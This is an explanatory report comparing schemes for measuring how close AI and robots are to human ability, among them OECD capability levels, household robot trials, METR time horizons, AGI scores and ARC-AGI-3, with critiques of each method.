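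Success rates with physical robots are similar, though the tasks differ. The Shanghai team tried 12 tabletop tasks, 20 times each, and its own model succeeded in 58% of trials. The comparison model, π0.5, a general-purpose robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 27%. In Physical Intelligence's own experiments, π0.5 had an 83% success rate in conditions similar to its training. Those experiments used different tasks, and the lower figure comes from researchers with a rival model, so neither figure establishes how good π0.5 is, and a single success rate means little without the test conditions.

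In September 2026, Figure ran a stricter test than its dishwasher video. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered, and had the robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. A robot passed only if it finished the whole task, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys, without a person stepping in for safety, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure had trained them on the same three chores elsewhere, so the trials tested how well they handled new homes and objects, not new tasks.

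Putting toys in a basket is close to the OECD's level 2 example for manipulation. Doing it in a stranger's living room is harder and arguably belongs at level 3, but Figure's robots succeeded only 56% of the time across the three chores. The OECD does not specify what success rate counts as reliable, but 56% would be hard to defend. On this evidence, household robots are still at level 2 on both scales, though much closer to level 3 than in 2025.

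### What a dishwasher demonstration would have to show

The OECD gives unloading a dishwasher as an example of level 4 manipulation, so Figure's January video might seem to show that a robot has reached that level. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, about an earlier demonstration, explains why the chore is difficult. A robot has to separate dishes from cluttered stacks, grip slippery or fragile items, and place them in racks with only centimetres to spare.

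Speed is probably the strongest part of the January demonstration. The robot performed 61 actions in four minutes, or about one every four seconds, and level 4 requires a robot to meet tight deadlines but not to be as efficient as a person. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* also states that nobody intervened or reset the scene. If so, there was no remote operator, and the video is evidence of the robot's skill rather than a person's. A robot could still qualify for level 4 if it asked someone to confirm a choice, because the level's description allows that.

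The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, that the robot might not cope with a different kitchen, and that the dishes were plastic. Even level 3 includes reflective and low-friction materials, such as steel pans and wet glasses in a kitchen. Level 4 adds heavy clutter and partly hidden objects.

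Repeated trials matter because small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a robot performs each of the 61 actions correctly 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It would finish the task in only about 54% of attempts (0.99^61). To finish 90% of the time, it would need to get each action right about 99.8% of the time.

A robot that can recover from mistakes can be less precise. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the Shanghai team had a robot make pour-over coffee and studied two steps at which it tended to mishandle the filter. After a failure, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. When the team added a component that used the record of the failed attempt to adjust the next one, the robot recovered in 94 and 82 trials, respectively.

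A convincing level 4 test could use the rules of Figure's 30-home trial. The robot would work in kitchens it had never entered, on the household's own dishes, with a time limit and no remote operator. A broken glass would count as a failure. A level 3 test could use tidier kitchens and a longer time limit, but both levels would require more than one successful run.

### Whether robots can learn dexterity without touch

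Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, doubts that current training methods will give robots human dexterity. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that people rely on a rich sense of touch to use their hands. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train robots on videos of people doing chores, which don't record what the hands feel. He says machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already knew how to capture the right data, but they have no comparable way to capture touch.

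Figure has replied mostly with results. Its *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to navigate a home from human video alone, with no robot demonstrations, but a navigation result does not answer an objection about hands.

The September trial is a better answer. Figure compared two versions of its model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but one had first learned from a large collection of human behaviour data. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that this version succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for the other. The human data evidently helped a great deal. The BEHAVIOR results also count against a strong version of Brooks's claim, since the competing systems had cameras, depth sensing and the positions of their own joints, but no sense of touch. However, a simulator doesn't reproduce everything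 about physical contact.

A robot can handle toys, towels and bedding clumsily without breaking anything. Brooks's objection is stronger near the top of the scale, where a robot must quickly reposition objects within its hand or help a person dress. Figure seems to accept part of the argument, because it has put touch sensors in its newer robot's fingertips. The remaining dispute is about how much touch data robots will need and whether anyone can collect it, and a robot could probably reach level 3 before it is settled.

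### Robotaxis and the top of the scale

The OECD lists high-performance driving in diverse, dynamic environments at level 5 for robotic intelligence. Yet Waymo was already selling rides in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco when the experts made their ratings in November 2024.

Waymo's cars do not fully meet that level 5 description. They operate in areas that the company has already mapped in detail. The map provides the position of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the software can deal mainly with what changes, such as other vehicles, pedestrians and roadworks. The cars' surroundings are dynamic, but less diverse than those of a human driver, who can rent a car in an unfamiliar country and set off. A car can also request advice from remote staff when its software can't determine how to proceed. The staff don't normally steer the car, but they supply some of the judgement that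 a level 5 robot would need to have itself.

Robotaxi safety figures measure the car together with its map and remote staff. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers on the same streets, that combination is safer than a human driver there. Judging how close the car alone is to human level would also require knowing how often it requests help from remote staff and how well it drives in unmapped places.

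Even a perfect self-driving car would not meet the rest of the level 5 description, which includes performing several complex tasks and setting creative goals. Because driving is a single task, the car might not meet the level 4 description either, which also requires multiple tasks, although the example would place it at level 5.

Level 3 fits robotaxis better. It covers multi-step tasks in moderately variable surroundings, including changes in weather and lighting and unfamiliar objects. A robotaxi has to find the passenger, choose a route, deal with traffic and stop somewhere safe. Driverless cars were doing this for paying customers in 2024. If the OECD's experts had considered robotaxis instead of delivery robots, they could reasonably have rated robotic intelligence at 3.

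## Other ways to measure the distance from human level

The case for rating robotic intelligence at 3 instead of 2 depends on which robots the experts consider. Every scheme for comparing AI with people involves choices like that. Other researchers disagree about which humans to use as the standard, whether scores should come from people's judgments or from tests, and whether an AI needs a body.

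### Percentiles, stages and an AGI score

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone (summarised in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). *Levels of AGI* also separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. General systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

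The comparison with skilled adults is strict. An AI's translations, for example, are compared with those of people who can translate, which most of the public can't do. A general system must also reach the 50th percentile on most tasks to count as Competent, so excellent mathematics doesn't make up for poor work elsewhere. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities make a system more general but don't require them for generality.

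Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought the division into narrow and general was too crude, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. *Levels of AGI* also came without a set of tests, so researchers still have to judge where a system belongs, as the OECD's experts did.

DeepMind has since started to fill that gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI and people the same tasks and reporting where the AI falls within the range of human results. Endigest lists the ten abilities it would test. They include several that the OECD also rates, such as metacognition, problem solving and social cognition, but no physical skills. The human sample would represent adults with an upper secondary education, an easier standard than skilled adults. Many of the tests did not yet exist, and Burnell and Kelly (2026),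 in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest to build some of them.

OpenAI has its own five stages of AI, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. The stages describe what a system is for and are not based on a test or a sample of people.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives AI systems a percentage score for how close they are to AGI, which it defines as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten cognitive domains, such as mathematics and working memory, each worth 10%. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a long history of testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

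In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The OECD's experts had identified the same weakness by analysing how LLMs are designed. The two assessments treat physical abilities differently. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains, so better robots would not raise the score.

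*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging because a high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten domain scores, would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to zero because it scored zero for memory storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that although the psychological theory is older than the dispute about AGI, people still had to choose how to adapt human tests to machines and weight them. The percentage is therefore more precise than the OECD's levels but still depends on judgement. Like those levels, it can't be read as a share of the distance to AGI.

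### Rating the questions as well as the AI

An average score is a poor guide to performance on any particular task. DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on problems from a well-known mathematics contest, but a user can't tell from that figure whether it will solve the next one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to fix this by measuring what each question demands. Two of the team, José Hernández-Orallo and Patrick Kyllonen, also wrote OECD scales.

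The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, each running from 0 for no demand to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability, such as packing ten easy sums into one item. An LLM used the scales to rate 16,108 test questions, and the researchers checked that the LLM's ratings agreed with people's.

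One example is a classic test for children. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

An LLM's results on the rated questions give it an ability score on each scale, which the team can compare with the demands of a new question. For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. In tests with 15 LLMs, this approach predicted success on new kinds of task better than the alternatives the team tried. It also showed that larger models mainly have more knowledge, while reasoning models are better at logic and, more surprisingly, at social understanding.

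The OECD's exposure measure also compares abilities with demands, but for whole occupations, and the OECD has not shown that the gaps predict anything. Zhou and colleagues checked their predictions against actual answers. But their scales cover only abilities an LLM can show and tasks someone has turned into test questions, so they leave out robots and much of social life.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

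METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for some tasks where it has no reliable times. An AI agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of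 success.

The curve has this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Solving for t gives the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the curve predicts success on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours × 1/4, or 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about 73 seconds. If β were 0.5, success would fall more gradually with task length, and the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes even though the 50% horizon was still two hours.

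A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

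METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon, the length of task AI can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no margin of error for the week, but it is likely to be wide, judging by an earlier estimate. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

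### Objections to the time horizon

The lack of long tasks explains much of that uncertainty. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the early estimates for the best models for resting on just 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. METR still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

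METR largely acknowledges the problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even an enlarged set had few tasks the newest models couldn't do. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. That should help, but human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured.

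Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons more than the rate at which they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We can therefore be more confident that AI is improving exponentially on these tasks than that its time horizon has reached a week.

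A second complaint is that the tasks are mostly about software. METR replies that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, and that it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This supports the trend, but it also means that no single horizon describes the level of AI in general. METR also compares AI with people new to a project, such as freelance contractors, who are often slower than employees who already know the code.

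Many readers object that a 50% success rate is useless in most jobs. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and says they follow a very similar trend to the 50% horizons. It does not publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. This is a fair defence of the method, but employers still can't learn from the chart how far an AI can work without supervision.

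Measuring a horizon in hours does not avoid the problem with ordinal scales, because a task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

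### Success rates on real research tasks

OpenAI has measured something similar on its own staff's work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, it estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

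A 46% success rate on tasks of that length suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, far short of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this kind of gap discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. He puts the 80% horizon that benchmarks would imply in September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

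The ratio of 133 is imprecise. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index of benchmark results rather than from METR's tests. Some of the tasks that OpenAI's staff give to agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But OpenAI's figures come from work that people wanted done, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can now do a week of a researcher's work. They are also consistent with fast progress, since the success rate doubled in seven months.

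METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, which is rarely true of research. Its November update includes some tasks without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than being useful to METR. METR had to ask people to judge the results, as the OECD does for abilities that no test covers.

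### Expert panels or benchmarks

Expert judgement has a clear advantage where no good test exists, as with most of social interaction. Experts can also decide how much weight to give a score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Deciding which score better reflects the model's ability takes judgement, because no benchmark can settle it.

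Panels are slow, however. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The OECD's November 2024 ratings were out of date before that rise began. A panel's ratings are also hard to check, since another group might read the same level description differently.

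The rise on ARC-AGI-3 also shows how quickly a benchmark can become less useful. At 79%, there is little room left to distinguish the next models, and a perfect score would show only that a model matches people in those environments. Developers also make the fastest progress on tasks they can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. An index of easily scored tests will tend to overstate progress towards human level, as Epoch AI's hand-graded trials of real work also suggest.

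An earlier study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by Songül Tolan and colleagues, combined the two methods. It linked more than 300 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to tasks that people do at work. Zhou and colleagues describe the study as using a rubric to decide whether each task or benchmark needed each ability. People judged what each test measures, and their judgements can outlast any one test because a new benchmark can replace an old one without changing the abilities.

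Tolan and colleagues counted how much research activity each benchmark attracted, not how well AI did on it, so their results show where researchers were working more than how close AI had come to human level. Their yes-or-no rating for each ability also leaves out how much of it a task needs. Zhou and colleagues built on this work by rating that amount. Adding their demand levels to the OECD's scales would probably improve the language and reasoning ratings more than another round of expert discussion would. Social interaction and robotics would still need expert panels until someone builds better tests.

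### Where OpenAI's models come out

No model has a published result on all of these schemes. OpenAI's models come closest to covering them all, so for each scheme the table shows the newest OpenAI model with a result. The table omits the demand scales because they give each model 18 separate scores.

| Scheme | Human standard | Who or what decides | Does a body count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
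| OECD indicators | Everything people can do in a domain | Expert panel, with tests where they exist | Yes | GPT-4o: level 3 of 5 for language, 2 for social interaction |
| Levels of AGI | Percentiles of skilled adults | Researchers' judgement | Helps, but not required | General systems of about 2024: "Emerging" |
| AGI score | A well-educated adult | Adapted psychological tests | No | GPT-5: 57% |
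| Time horizon | Working time of skilled professionals | Mostly automatic scoring | No | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Time a person would need | OpenAI's estimate | No | Agents of October 2026: 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People, who can solve every environment | Automatic scoring | No | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% on the standard set-up |

The schemes that try to cover the whole range of human abilities have the oldest results, and those with results for current models cover much less of that range. The gap between "Emerging" and a working week is therefore due partly to two years of progress and partly to differences in what the schemes measure. Rating GPT-6.2 Astra on the OECD's scales or giving it the AGI tests would help to show how much each contributes.
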